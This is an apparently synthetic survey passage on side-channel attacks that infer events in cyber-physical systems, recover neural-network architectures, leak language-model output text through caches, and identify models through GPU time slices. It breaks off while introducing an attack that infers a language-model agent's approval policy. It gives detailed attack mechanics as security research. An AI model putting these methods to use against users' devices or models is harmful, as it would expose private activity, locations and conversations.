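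Cai and Phan (2026) present a more general attack, called STAMP, in *Inferring Sensitive Events in Multi-Mode Cyber-Physical Systems via Scheduling Side Channels*. They use "mode" to mean which tasks are active across the whole system, how often they run and how long they take. For example, a home-security system may change mode when the owner leaves and it starts to analyse its camera images. The attacker does not need to know the task parameters, the scheduling policy or which task reacts to an event.

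The attacker needs labelled examples. To collect them before the attack, the attacker runs the same applications on one or more devices of their own, triggers the events of interest and records the observer's timing. The attacker must also get the observer's code onto the victim's device, either inside an existing task or as a new one. Cai and Phan suggest that a compromised software component or a third-party application could provide this access, but their experiments begin with the observer already installed.

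At the start and end of each of its own jobs, the observer records the time and the number of the core it is running on. The start-to-start interval between consecutive jobs shows how long the observer had to wait for the processor, and the start-to-finish interval of each job shows whether anything interrupted it. Core numbers help because the operating system decides where to place a program partly by how busy the cores are. Recent versions of Android and Linux can hide system-wide load statistics from ordinary programs, but a program can still time itself and check which core it is on.

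In Cai and Phan's illustration, an observer task shares one core with two higher-priority tasks. Every job takes 1 unit of time, and the observer has a period of 4. In one mode the other tasks have periods of 2 and 6, and in the other mode both have a period of 4. If all three tasks start together, the intervals between the starts of the observer's jobs repeat the pattern 2, 4, 6 in the first mode and are always 4 in the second. The average interval is 4 in both modes, so an attacker who measured only the average would miss the change.

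### Finding the moment of a change

STAMP finds mode changes with changepoint detection, a statistical method that divides a series of measurements into stretches that each look uniform. The method chooses the division with the lowest total cost:

$$\min \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{c} C(\text{segment } i) + \beta\,(c-1) \right]$$

Here $c$ is the number of segments and $C$ measures how much the values within a segment vary, for instance as the sum of their squared distances from the segment's average. The penalty $\beta$ makes the method less likely to add a change for a small fluctuation. If the series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 is treated as a single segment, its average is 3 and each value has a squared distance of 4, for a total of 24. Splitting the series after the third value reduces this total to 0 but adds $\beta$, so the method reports a change if $\beta$ is below 24.

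Looking for changes directly in the observer's measurements works badly because a single long delay can look like a change. Filtering out such delays can remove real evidence, since some modes differ mainly in their rare long delays. STAMP therefore first summarises the measurements in overlapping windows of about 100 jobs, computing the variance and several percentiles for each window, such as the 99th, which is the value that 99% of the measurements do not exceed. These summaries can separate a mode with a few extreme delays from one with many moderate delays, even when the two have the same average and variance. STAMP then looks for changes in the series of summaries, which is also much shorter than the original series.

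Cai and Phan tested this step on 6,400 simulated task sets. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 7.5 seconds of the true change. Precision was 0.99 and recall 0.83, so almost all reported changes were real, but the observer missed about one in six real changes. Detection was easier when a change affected more tasks and when the processor was busier. They tuned two settings separately for each task set on the same simulation they then scored, so the figures describe a very well-prepared attacker. STAMP was less reliable against a scheduler that randomises release times, but it could still detect changes.

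### Explicit and latent modes

STAMP's next step depends on what the attacker knows about the system. In a system with explicit modes, the attacker knows the list of modes and what each one means, such as "home" and "away". STAMP labels each detected segment with a mode, then infers events from the sequence of labels. A classifier made of many decision trees, trained on labelled examples, chooses each label using features such as how often a job starts late, how often the next one starts early to catch up, how much longer than usual a job takes to finish, and how often the observer moves between cores.

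Latent modes are modes that the attacker cannot name or match to events. A vehicle's software may change its workload many times on one trip, and no single change identifies the road. When modes are latent, STAMP skips the search for mode changes and classifies the whole recording at once. It has to preserve the order of the measurements because two routes may cause similar bursts of delay at different points of the trip. STAMP ranks each measurement against the rest of the same trip to show where the long delays fall. It also ranks each measurement against earlier ones from the same device to show whether the delays are long for that device.

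Those earlier measurements come from a calibration phase on the victim's device, when the observer records its timing during normal use. The attacker doesn't need to know what was happening at the time. For explicit modes, STAMP typically takes the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each feature from this recording and rescales the feature to map these to 0 and 1. A fast desktop computer and a slow development board may show very different delays in the same mode, and rescaling makes the delays comparable.

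Calibration helps only if the recording covers a similar range of activity on both devices. If a homeowner stayed home for the whole recording, STAMP would stretch the small variations within one mode across the full scale, and the classifier could mistake them for changes of mode.

### A home-security system

The test of explicit modes used ZoneMinder, an application that analyses video from security cameras. Cai and Phan connected two cameras to a Raspberry Pi 4B, gave ZoneMinder the highest priority and reserved a core for it. The three modes had motion detection turned on for neither camera, one camera or both. A program changed the mode at random every 30 to 120 seconds, and the observer ran every 5 ms.

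When the researchers trained and tested STAMP on this device, it identified every mode correctly and placed more than 99% of the changes within 8 seconds of the true time. Over 24 hours, its reconstruction matched the true mode 97.6% of the time. They then upgraded ZoneMinder, changed the processor's frequency setting and ran the attack for 30 days without retraining, and accuracy changed by less than 0.2%. The analysis used 0.28% of the processor.

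An attacker whose hardware differs from the victim's has a harder task. To test this case, Cai and Phan added a desktop computer and another small board, then trained STAMP on two of the three devices at a time and tested it on the third. It named the mode correctly in 94.7% of cases, averaged over 12 combinations of the observer's period and processor use. Without the rescaling step, accuracy fell by 7.8%. Guessing among three equally common modes would be right 33% of the time, so the timing clearly identifies the modes. Three devices are too few to show how much accuracy would vary across the hardware people have at home.

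The calibration also favoured the attacker, because STAMP used the first half of each recording, which contained frequent random changes of mode. A real household might change mode twice a day, so an observer would have to record for much longer to cover the same range. The experiment also inferred the state of the cameras, which indicates whether anyone is home only if the owner reliably turns on motion detection when leaving.

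### Which road a car is on

For latent modes, Cai and Phan used adaptive Monte Carlo localisation (AMCL), a method that many robots and some autonomous vehicles use to find their position on a map. AMCL keeps many guesses, called particles, about where the vehicle is. It checks each particle against the latest laser scan and shifts its guesses towards those that fit best. How often it does this depends on the vehicle's speed and changes in its surroundings, so the processor time it needs varies along a route.

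The sensor data came from the Oxford RobotCar dataset, which researchers recorded by driving a car repeatedly along the same route through Oxford. Cai and Phan divided the route into seven segments, treated each as a separate route and obtained 126 usable recordings. They replayed the recordings through AMCL on one desktop computer and four servers. AMCL and the observer shared one reserved core, and AMCL had the higher priority.

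For each test, STAMP trained on four of the machines and nine-tenths of the recordings, then classified the remaining recordings on the fifth machine. It identified the correct segment 86.0% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 88.6%, when the observer ran every 5 ms, and stayed above 83% when it ran less often. STAMP had no labelled data from the fifth machine, but its calibration used unlabelled data from that machine, including recordings of the same seven segments, though not the recording being tested. An attacker would have similar data if the victim's vehicle drove its usual routes during calibration.

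The duration of a recording alone identified the segment 44.4% of the time, against 14.3% for a random guess. Some of the attack's success therefore comes from knowing exactly where a route begins and ends. Cai and Phan assume that each recording covers exactly one route, and argue that this is realistic for deliveries because AMCL updates its estimate only when the vehicle moves, so the observer can see when it stops. However, the researchers cut the Oxford segments from a longer drive. On a continuous drive, the attacker would have to find the boundaries before using this classifier, and the test does not measure how well that would work.

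### An earlier attack through the cache

Luo, Myers and Suh (2020), in *Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels*, had already inferred routes from the same data through the processor's cache. Their attack works because AMCL uses more particles when it is less certain of the vehicle's position, which they found often happens in a turn. AMCL nearly always used either its minimum or maximum number of particles, for example 500 or 16,000. More particles take up more memory, so AMCL pushes more of other programs' data out of the cache.

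Like the observer on Chen and colleagues' simulated drone, the attacking program fills the cache and then checks how much AMCL has pushed out. One statistical model uses these measurements to classify the number of particles as high or low at each moment, and a second matches the resulting sequence to a route. On the seven Oxford segments, the attack was right 74.6% of the time when it used a single core's cache and 73.0% when it used the larger cache that all the cores share. The shared-cache attack also works when the attacking program and AMCL run on different cores.

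Luo and colleagues also fed the true particle numbers to the second model to simulate perfect cache measurements. Accuracy rose only to 79.4%, so most of the errors came from routes that look alike in this kind of trace. The number of particles shows that a car is turning but not whether it is turning left or right. The researchers expected the attack to do worse on a grid of city streets, where many routes are mirror images, and on long motorways with few turns.

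The table sets these results beside Cai and Phan's for the same seven segments.

| Method | Labelled training data from the test machine? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None needed | 14.3% |
| STAMP's test data, duration only | No | 44.4% |
| STAMP's method for explicit modes | No | 73.0% |
| STAMP without calibration on the device | No | 80.6% |
| STAMP's full method for latent modes | No | 86.0% |
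| Cache attack, cache shared by all cores | Yes | 73.0% |
| Cache attack, cache of one core | Yes | 74.6% |
| Cache attack with the true particle numbers | Yes | 79.4% |

STAMP's higher score does not show that the scheduler leaks more than the cache. Luo and colleagues trained and tested on one machine, which should have made their task easier, but STAMP had other advantages, including calibration data and far more frequent measurements (every 5 to 100 ms, compared with every 100 or 300 ms for the cache attack). The two studies also used different versions of AMCL and different classifiers. Comparing the side channels themselves would require recording both during the same drives and analysing them with equally powerful models.

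Both studies replayed recorded data, so neither car had to drive itself while the attack ran. An autonomous vehicle would also be running cameras, object detection and path planning, whose changing computing demands could hide those of AMCL or give the attacker more clues. Luo and colleagues also simulated a small robot in a maze of 16 by 16 cells. Given the robot's starting point, their attack placed it within three cells of its true position about 75% of the time, compared with 20% for random guesses. An attacker can therefore sometimes estimate a position without a recording of that exact trip, but still needs a map and training runs in the same place.

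### A robot driving itself

Cai and Phan also tested STAMP on a physical robot. Its path planner, Timed Elastic Band, adjusts the planned path to avoid obstacles, and the planner's processor use depends on the surroundings. The robot drove straight ahead, turned right or made a U-turn, with or without a box in the way. They repeated each of these six scenarios ten times, giving 60 recordings. The observer shared a core with the planner and ran at a lower priority.

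STAMP identified the correct scenario in 53 of the 60 recordings, or 88.3%, compared with 17% for random guessing. It identified the route correctly 90% of the time and the obstacle 97% of the time. Because there were so few recordings, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 77.8% to 94.2%. Training and testing used the same robot and the same few manoeuvres. The result shows that the signal remains usable on a moving machine, but an attacker in an unfamiliar building would face many more possible paths and have labelled examples of few of them.

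### What would expose a perception network

None of the localisation or planning programs in these studies was a neural network. AMCL compares particles with a map, and Timed Elastic Band solves a geometric optimisation problem. STAMP uses a small neural network to identify routes, but that network is part of the attacker's analysis. The same kind of attack would expose a perception network only if the network's demand for processor time changed with something the attacker wants to know.

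A network that does the same arithmetic for every image and runs at a fixed rate would leave the same timing pattern in a town as on an empty road. Luo and colleagues similarly note that a Kalman filter's memory accesses hardly depend on the values it processes. The filter Babar and colleagues describe has two modes only because a reading is sometimes missing. Luo and colleagues expect more vehicle software to adapt its workload. They give the neural-network object detector Faster R-CNN as an example, but they did not attack it.

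A fixed network could still leak information if the system around it changes. A car might start a pedestrian detector only in towns, process more images per second at high speed or switch to a smaller model to save power. The perception network from the earlier example runs every 50 ms. If each run takes 15 ms, an observer's 2 ms jobs, scheduled every 20 ms, start 5, 20, 25, 15 and 35 ms apart. With a smaller model that takes 8 ms, the intervals become 12, 20, 20, 20 and 28 ms. The average is 20 ms either way, but the percentiles differ, so STAMP could in principle detect the switch.

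The change also has to affect a processor core that the observer uses. If the network runs on a GPU while its CPU program sleeps, a switch to a larger model may barely alter the observer's timing. Starting or stopping the network would be easier to notice, because the CPU has to prepare images and handle results while the network is in use. On a chip with several cores, the operating system might also move the observer to a different core when the network starts, unless the designer has fixed each program to its own core.

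Finally, the attacker would need labelled recordings in which the same changes in workload accompany the same events. If two events make the network do the same amount of work, STAMP cannot distinguish them. The load from other programs can change at the same time, and Luo and colleagues suggest either treating this as noise or training on the combined pattern. STAMP kept working after the ZoneMinder upgrade, but an update that replaced the neural network could change the running time much more, and the attacker would then have to record new examples.

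## Recovering a network's architecture through a shared CPU cache

A perception network that does the same arithmetic for every image reveals nothing about the road, but the traces it leaves in the processor's caches can still identify the network. In 2018, several groups used timing to recover all or part of an architecture. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas described the most detailed attack in *Cache Telepathy* (2020), which they first circulated in 2018. They tested the attack on two well-known image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They assumed a cloud service that hosts a confidential network and also lets customers upload their own code. They chose CPUs because companies such as Facebook and Amazon then relied on them heavily for inference.

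### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

A cache stores data and program code in units called lines, typically 64 bytes each. The attacker times reads of chosen lines. Yan and colleagues used two versions of this technique.

Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share some memory. They often do, because operating systems normally load one copy of a library for every program to read. The attacker flushes one line of the library's code out of the cache, waits briefly and reads it again. A fast read, under 75 clock cycles on Yan and colleagues' machine, means the victim ran that code during the wait.

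Prime+Probe is the fill-and-check method that Luo and colleagues used on a vehicle's localisation software, and it requires no shared memory. Each line can occupy only one small group of places in the cache, called a set. The attacker fills the victim's set with their own data and later times how long it takes to read back. A slow read, over 500 cycles in the same experiment, means that something pushed out part of that data. Prime+Probe is noisier than Flush+Reload, because any program that uses the set can cause a slow read, and the attacker must first find addresses that fall into the right set. However, it works in more places, because most cloud providers had stopped merging identical memory pages, which removed the sharing that Flush+Reload depends on.

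### From layers to blocks

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the whole layer amounts to multiplying the input by a matrix of weights. A convolution layer can take the same form. The software writes each filter (the small grid of weights that slides over the image) as one row of a matrix, and each patch of the input that a filter covers as one column of another. With $D_{in}$ input channels, $D_{out}$ filters of width $R$ and an output of $W \times H$ positions, the dimensions are

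$$(D_{out} \times D_{in}R^2)\cdot(D_{in}R^2 \times WH) = (D_{out} \times WH)$$

A channel is one full grid of values, such as the amount of red in each pixel or the response to one filter.

These matrices are too large for the cache, so libraries such as OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL multiply them in blocks. Before multiplying a block, the library copies it into a buffer, using a different routine for each of the two matrices. The attacker monitors one line of code in each copying routine, checking every 2,000 cycles, and sees a regular pattern of calls. The number of calls gives the number of blocks, and the block sizes are in OpenBLAS's public source code. The last blocks are usually smaller, and the time taken to process them shows how much smaller. Counting whole multiplications gives the number of layers.

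MKL is closed source, but Yan and colleagues found its block sizes by enlarging a test matrix until the library used one more block.

### One layer worked through

For a convolution layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels, 128 output channels and a 56 by 56 output, the filter matrix has 128 rows and 64 × 9 = 576 columns. The patch matrix has 576 rows and 56 × 56 = 3,136 columns. The attacker therefore has to recover the dimensions 128, 576 and 3,136.

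On Yan and colleagues' machine, OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 for the largest of these dimensions and 256 for the middle one, and copied the smallest in strips of 24. When a dimension doesn't divide evenly, the library combines the remainder with the last full block and splits the total in half. With perfect measurements, the attacker would see the following:

| True dimension | How the library divides it | What the attacker observes | Estimate |
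|---|---|---|---|
| 3,136 | 5 blocks of 512, 2 of 288 | 7 blocks, the last taking 56.25% of the usual time | 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136 |
| 576 | 1 block of 256, 2 of 160 | 3 blocks, the last taking 62.5% of the usual time | 256 + 2 × 0.625 × 256 = 576 |
| 128 | 6 strips of up to 24 | 6 strips | 121 to 144 |

Real measurements contain errors, but the attacker can correct many of them by assuming a conventional design. If filter counts are multiples of 64, the only possibility between 121 and 144 is 128. If the output is square, its area must be a square number. Overestimating the duration of the last block by 5% would raise the estimated area from 3,136 to about 3,165, but the nearest square is still 3,136.

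The 576 is ambiguous because 64 channels with 3 by 3 filters and 576 channels with 1 by 1 filters both produce it. The previous layer's filter count resolves this. If the previous layer had 64 filters, this layer has 64 input channels, and 576/64 = 9 gives a filter width of 3. The previous layer also reveals padding, the border of zeros added around an image. Without padding, a 3 by 3 filter would shrink a 56 by 56 input to 54 by 54, so an output of 3,136 positions (56 by 56) shows that the designer added a border.

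The matrix dimensions do not determine every detail of the network. A 1 × 9 filter gives the same dimensions as a 3 × 3 one, so Yan and colleagues assume square filters, which nearly all networks use. If the next layer's patch matrix has only 784 (28 × 28) columns, the image's width and height have halved. The cause could be a pooling layer or a convolution that moves its filters two pixels at a time, and the dimensions do not show which. They also do not reveal the activation function, the simple non-linear step applied after a layer, but the attacker can distinguish some of these functions by checking whether the network calls the standard mathematics library.

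Small layers are harder to recover. If either of the two larger dimensions is at most twice its block size, the attacker has no full block to compare with the smaller ones. A layer with 1 by 1 filters and 64 input channels has a dimension of 64 instead of the example's 576, and the attacker learns only that it is at most 512. Many layers in ResNet-50 are this small.

ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition lengthens the pause before the next multiplication, and it only works if the two outputs have the same dimensions. Yan and colleagues used both clues to reconstruct the connections in the first of ResNet-50's four kinds of module. In the last two kinds, the pauses were too short to reveal a shortcut.

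### How many candidates remained

Yan and colleagues measured success by how many architectures remained consistent with the trace. To count the candidates before the attack, they assumed that the attacker already knew the number and types of layers. Each convolution layer could have one of 32 filter counts and one of 11 filter sizes, giving 352 combinations. VGG-16 repeats five distinct layers, so it has 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. ResNet-50 has far more, mainly because it has 16 distinct layers, four in each kind of module. Not knowing how those layers connect multiplies the number by about a million.

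| Attack and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No side channel | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of candidate architectures left at the end matters more than the size of the reduction. In the 2018 draft, Yan and colleagues counted every layer of VGG-16 separately and started with more than 10³⁵ candidates, but they still ended with 16.

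If each remaining candidate took two GPU-days to train at $3 an hour, an attacker would pay about $2,000 to train them all for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50 on OpenBLAS. With MKL and Flush+Reload, ResNet-50 would cost over $884,000. Prime+Probe on MKL leaves 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates, too many to train, because MKL multiplies small matrices with a simpler routine that skips the copying, and Prime+Probe could not track that routine.

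The experiment ran on a four-core Intel workstation with little other activity. The victim ran on a single thread fixed to one core, and the attacker ran on another core. Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards have ARM processors, so an attacker would have to adapt the method before using it on a drone that carries one of these boards. Both test networks were public designs. An attacker who suspected a public design would compare the trace with a list of known networks, so the size of the search space matters mainly for custom architectures.

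### Attacks that recover less

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, took the simpler approach of recognising a known design. They used Flush+Reload on TensorFlow, the framework that calls the matrix library, and monitored one function for each kind of operation to find the number and order of convolutions, poolings, activations and other operations. On average they miscounted no more than about three operations, out of 62 in VGG19 and 173 in ResNet50. They argue that the attack also works when a GPU does the arithmetic, because the CPU still calls these functions. Their method does not recover the number of neurons or the filter sizes, but Cache Telepathy often can.

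Hong and colleagues then trained decision trees on 650 recordings of 13 networks. The trees identified the right network 90% of the time on average, compared with about 8% for random guessing. The researchers emphasise the best tree's accuracy of 100%, but the average is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

The total running time reveals much less. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) used it to estimate only a network's depth, or number of layers. Deeper networks usually take longer to run, but so do wider ones. In their data, one 16-layer network took 0.86 seconds, while a 19-layer network with fewer weights took 0.55. The researchers timed 100 networks on one server and trained several statistical models to predict depth from time. The best model had a typical error of about two layers (a mean squared error of 3.8).

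Duddu and colleagues report the correct depth for all three of their test networks, which had 9, 11 and 13 layers. The raw estimates were 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8, and the researchers rounded each one up. Ordinary rounding would have given 10 for the second network. Their timer counted only the processor time that the neural network used, which a remote customer cannot measure. They describe how an attacker might subtract communication delays, but they did not test this.

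With the depth fixed, an automated search built networks that imitated the targets' answers. The imitations were 85% to 86% accurate, compared with 88% to 90% for the targets, although their layers were different. The researchers did not run the same search without the depth estimate, so it is unclear how much the timing information helped.

### What an architecture is worth

An architecture determines how many weights a network has but not their values. The layer in the worked example has 128 × 576 = 73,728 weights, and the block counts would be the same whatever their values. Hong and colleagues checked this for TensorFlow by changing the inputs and weights while recording which code ran. TensorFlow multiplied matrices the same way each time, so they could not recover the inputs or the weights. Cache Telepathy recovers no weights either, although Mohammadi and colleagues credit this family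 of attacks with recovering parameters as well as architecture.

Knowing the architecture makes other attacks easier. In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs to the victim's network and trains a substitute to give the same answers. This works best if the substitute has the same architecture. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, often starts by training networks with the victim's architecture. A substitute also lets the attacker prepare deceptive inputs in private. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a browser extension monitors an antivirus program's neural network. The attacker trains a similar network and adjusts malware until that network classifies it as safe, without having to submit a suspicious file to the antivirus program.

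Knowing the architecture is most useful to an attacker when it identifies a network whose weights are public. Many developers take a published network and retrain only its last few layers on their own data. An attacker who recognises the published network can download it to get most of the victim's weights. Hong and colleagues found that an observer present during training could also tell which layers the developer had left unchanged. A car maker that adapted a public object detector this way would be exposed even if it kept its training data secret.

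### What it costs to hide the pattern

The simplest defence is never to let two customers share a server, but Yan and colleagues called this extreme because it wastes so much capacity. Turning off shared memory pages wastes less, but it stops only Flush+Reload.

Cache partitioning works against Prime+Probe. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, for example, reserves part of the last-level cache for each application, so the attacker's data and the victim's no longer evict each other. Each application then has less cache, so the matrix library would have to use smaller blocks. The partition would have to cover both code and data. In their draft, Yan and colleagues considered the tradeoff worthwhile but did not measure the slowdown.

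Changing the library is difficult because matrix multiplication would use the cache very badly without blocks. In the draft, Yan and colleagues proposed a milder change, removing one optimisation from the first round of copying, and predicted that this would make two of the three dimensions hard to recover. By the final version, they thought it would only slightly inconvenience the attacker. They also suggest shrinking the matrices through quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. But quantisation does not in itself remove rows or columns, and they acknowledge that large layers would remain exposed.

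Hong and colleagues tried confusing the attacker instead. They ran a tiny decoy network next to ResNet50, so that calls from both appeared in the same trace. The attacker's counting errors rose from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211, and the running time rose by 33% to 47%. With that increase, a perception network that needs 15 ms would need 20 to 22 ms, and a designer would have to allow for the extra time in every period. An attacker who knew about the decoy might learn to subtract its calls. Disguising part of ResNet50 with extra computation took 34% more time and caused only about 29 errors.

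### Language models on personal computers

Since 2018, many of the networks that people run have become public. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards running language models on laptops and desktops, with Llama, Mistral and Phi among the common choices. Anyone can download these models and read their specifications, so their architectures are not secret. An attacker may still want to know which model is running, and unpublished designs are still worth protecting. Counting blocks might also work on language models, since they too consist mostly of matrix multiplications. But a model generating text for a single user often multiplies a matrix by one column of numbers, for which libraries tend to use other routines.

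Recent cache attacks on language models target the text itself. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. The software uses the number of each input token to look up a row in a table, a step called token embedding. According to *I Know What You Said* (2025), this lookup usually happens on the CPU even when a GPU runs the rest of the model. The row depends on the token, so cache activity can reveal the token. The model feeds each new token back in as input, so the timing of the lookups gives the order of the output. The prompt is harder to reconstruct because the model processes the prompt's tokens together, which scrambles their order.

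Weiss and colleagues attack the other end of the process, where the software turns each new token number back into text. They argue that this makes their attack more general than earlier ones, which depended on particular memory arrangements or kinds of model. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the text-conversion library's shared code to detect when a conversion happens. At that moment, the attacker uses Prime+Probe to find which sets of the core's smallest data cache the lookup touched. Many tokens look alike in this trace, so the attacker groups similar patterns and trains a second language model to turn the sequence of groups into likely sentences.

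The researchers tested the attack on a laptop and a desktop, using conversations, medical questions and programming tasks. They also tested it on OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run locally. They report recovering text with the right meaning, but not necessarily the exact words. The attacker's language model fills gaps with whatever usually comes next, so it should recover ordinary sentences better than passwords or account numbers, which are hard to predict from context.

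For the attack to work, the attacker's program must run on the same physical core as the victim's at the same time. This is possible on processors with simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. The attacker's program must also first collect labelled examples by sending its own prompts to the local model. In one of the two main text-conversion libraries, the table's position in memory can change whenever the model restarts, and the attacker would then have to collect new examples. Partitioning the last-level cache would not prevent the attack, because the leak is in a smaller cache inside the core. Turning off simultaneous multithreading would block this version of the attack, but Weiss and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the processor's performance by 25% to 35%, and the feature is on by default in most consumer machines.

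## Identifying models from the time slices of a shared GPU

When a GPU does most of a network's arithmetic, a program that runs only on the CPU can measure little of it, but one that also uses the GPU can time the network there. By default, an NVIDIA GPU gives applications time slices in turn, so each one waits while the others use it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) used these waits in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* to identify which of 20 image-recognition networks another program was training.

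### How the GPU takes turns

A program on the CPU sends the GPU a stream of functions called kernels. One kernel might multiply two matrices and the next might apply an activation function. The driver keeps each application's waiting kernels in a separate group, and a scheduler in the GPU's hardware serves the groups in turn. During its time slice, an application has the whole GPU, even if it needs only a small part. The slice ends when the application runs out of work or reaches a limit.

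NVIDIA has not fully documented the limit, so Kim and colleagues measured it at about 2 ms on all three GPUs they tested. Unlike in ScheduLeak, the observer does not need a lower priority than the victim, because the GPU runs the applications in turn.

### Timing another program's turn

Suppose the limit is 2 ms and the observer sends the GPU a kernel that does nothing but wait for 2.2 ms. The kernel runs for 2 ms and reaches the limit with 0.2 ms left. The GPU switches to a perception network that has 1.4 ms of work ready, then switches back, and the observer's kernel finishes 3.6 ms after it started. The observer subtracts the kernel's 2.2 ms and learns that the network held the GPU for 1.4 ms.

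A kernel slightly shorter than the limit would finish within one slice and reveal nothing. The table compares the two kernels over several of the network's turns, ignoring the GPU's switching time.

| What the network has to run | 2.2 ms observer kernel takes | 1.8 ms observer kernel takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
| A 0.6 ms kernel | 2.8 ms | 1.8 ms |
| A 1.4 ms kernel | 3.6 ms | 1.8 ms |
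| The first 2 ms of a 3 ms kernel | 4.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
| The last 1 ms of that kernel | 3.2 ms | 1.8 ms |

The last two rows show that the observer cannot tell whether turns of 2 ms and 1 ms came from one long kernel or two shorter ones. It may also miss turns that fall between its own kernels.

Kim and colleagues measured the actual time-slice limit by running kernels that only waited, for different lengths of time, alongside a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices for about 1.8 ms at a time. Kernels up to 2 ms long took as long as they did on an idle GPU. Starting at 2.1 ms, kernels took about 2 ms longer, which was the other program's 1.8 ms turn plus about 0.2 ms of overhead. Roughly every additional 2 ms of kernel length added another delay of the same size.

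For the attack on their RTX 3080, they chose a 2.5 ms kernel, which spans one of the victim's turns. A 4.5 ms kernel would span two turns and measure only their total length, so turns of 0.6 and 1.4 ms would look the same as two turns of 1 ms.

### Why the attack needs no shared cache

The waiting kernel is an empty loop in a single GPU thread. It does not read memory or compete for the cache. It is delayed only while the victim is running on the GPU, so splitting the cache or memory between the two programs would not remove the delay.

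The observer also needs no special rights. It uses an ordinary function in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to record the time before and after its kernel, with a resolution of half a microsecond. Some earlier attacks counted GPU clock cycles or used a second GPU thread as a clock. Neither method works here, because on a recent GPU those clocks stop while another application is running.

### Naming one network out of twenty

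The 20 candidate models came from an example training program for PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. Eight belonged to the VGG family, eight were ResNets or their variants, and four were versions of ShuffleNet, a design for devices with little computing power. Kim and colleagues tested three desktop graphics cards from successive generations, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090.

The victim trained each network on 4,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Different designs produced visibly different sequences of delays. VGG-13 often produced readings of about 4.5 ms, which correspond to victim turns on the GPU of about 1.8 ms. The version with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's output, also produced readings of 3 to 4 ms, which correspond to turns of about 0.3 to 1.3 ms.

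The attacker first recorded many training epochs (passes through the training images) for every candidate model. The attacker used these recordings to train an LSTM, a neural network suited to sequences, to identify the model from the delays. The number of recordings is unclear because the paper gives 100 per model but 20,000 in total, which would be 1,000 per model.

The test measured how well the classifier could identify the network from a single epoch. Its average F1 score over the three cards was 94.80% when the victim trained on the same photographs that the attacker had used for profiling, and 94.00% when the victim used different ones. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The timing pattern therefore depends mostly on the network and very little on the particular photographs. Both sets came from ImageNet, though, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens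 when the victim changes the image size or processes more images at once.

In the paper, "model recovery" means only picking a name from a list of candidate models. The attack recovers no weights and, unlike Cache Telepathy, does not reconstruct the dimensions of an unknown design. It would give a network outside the list the name of the candidate it most resembled.

### When other programs use the GPU

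In the main test, only the observer and the victim used the GPU. Kim and colleagues then added one, two or three copies of a benchmark program on the RTX 4090. The table gives the F1 score for each combination of background load during profiling and during the attack.

| Copies running during profiling | 1 copy during attack | 2 copies during attack | 3 copies during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
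| 2 | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| 3 | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

When the number of copies was the same during profiling and the attack, the average was 85.87%. When it differed, the average fell to 67.67%, and the worst result, 50.16%, came from profiling with one copy and attacking with three. Running extra programs hurt the attack much less than changing the number of copies after profiling. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool to check how busy the GPU is and pick a matching set of recordings, but they did not test this. The background programs were also identical, and a car that runs a lane detector, a map display and a driver-monitoring camera at varying rates would be harder to match.

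### Training runs and single inferences

All the victims in this experiment were training runs. Kim and colleagues chose training partly because it repeats the same steps over many epochs, giving an attacker many chances. Training passes each batch of images forward through the layers, sends the errors back through them and updates the weights. A vehicle normally runs only inference, which makes just the forward pass, often on one image at a time. Inference therefore runs fewer kernels, which tend to be shorter, and would leave a shorter and simpler trace.

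An inference can take only milliseconds on embedded hardware. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, measured how many images per second several networks could reliably process on a Jetson Orin Nano. The rate was 134 for the small network MobileNetV2, or about 7.5 ms per image, and 33 for the much larger ConvNeXt Large, or about 30 ms. If the GPU's slices were also limited to 2 ms, these networks would need about 4 and 15 full slices per image. Kim and colleagues' classifier reads the delays ten at a time, so one run of the smaller network might not produce enough of them.

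However, a perception network that runs one inference every 50 ms gives an attacker 1,200 traces a minute to combine. The idle periods between runs would help to separate the traces, because the observer's kernel takes only 2.5 ms when the network is idle. The attacker could also use the same readings to tell when each inference started, to within a few milliseconds, and may want to know this even if the network's identity is public.

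Inference software can also change the pattern. Martín and colleagues converted their networks for the Jetson with TensorRT, an NVIDIA tool that merges layers and picks the fastest kernels for the device. The same architecture could leave different traces on two boards, so an attacker would need recordings from the same board and a similar software version.

### The same measurement during inference

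*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that time slices can leak information during inference, although it tested a language model on a data-centre GPU, the NVIDIA A100. It timed the model using code adapted from Kim and colleagues' published work. The attacker already knew which model was running and wanted to learn whether the operator had told it to ask for approval before consequential actions, such as deleting files, or to act first.

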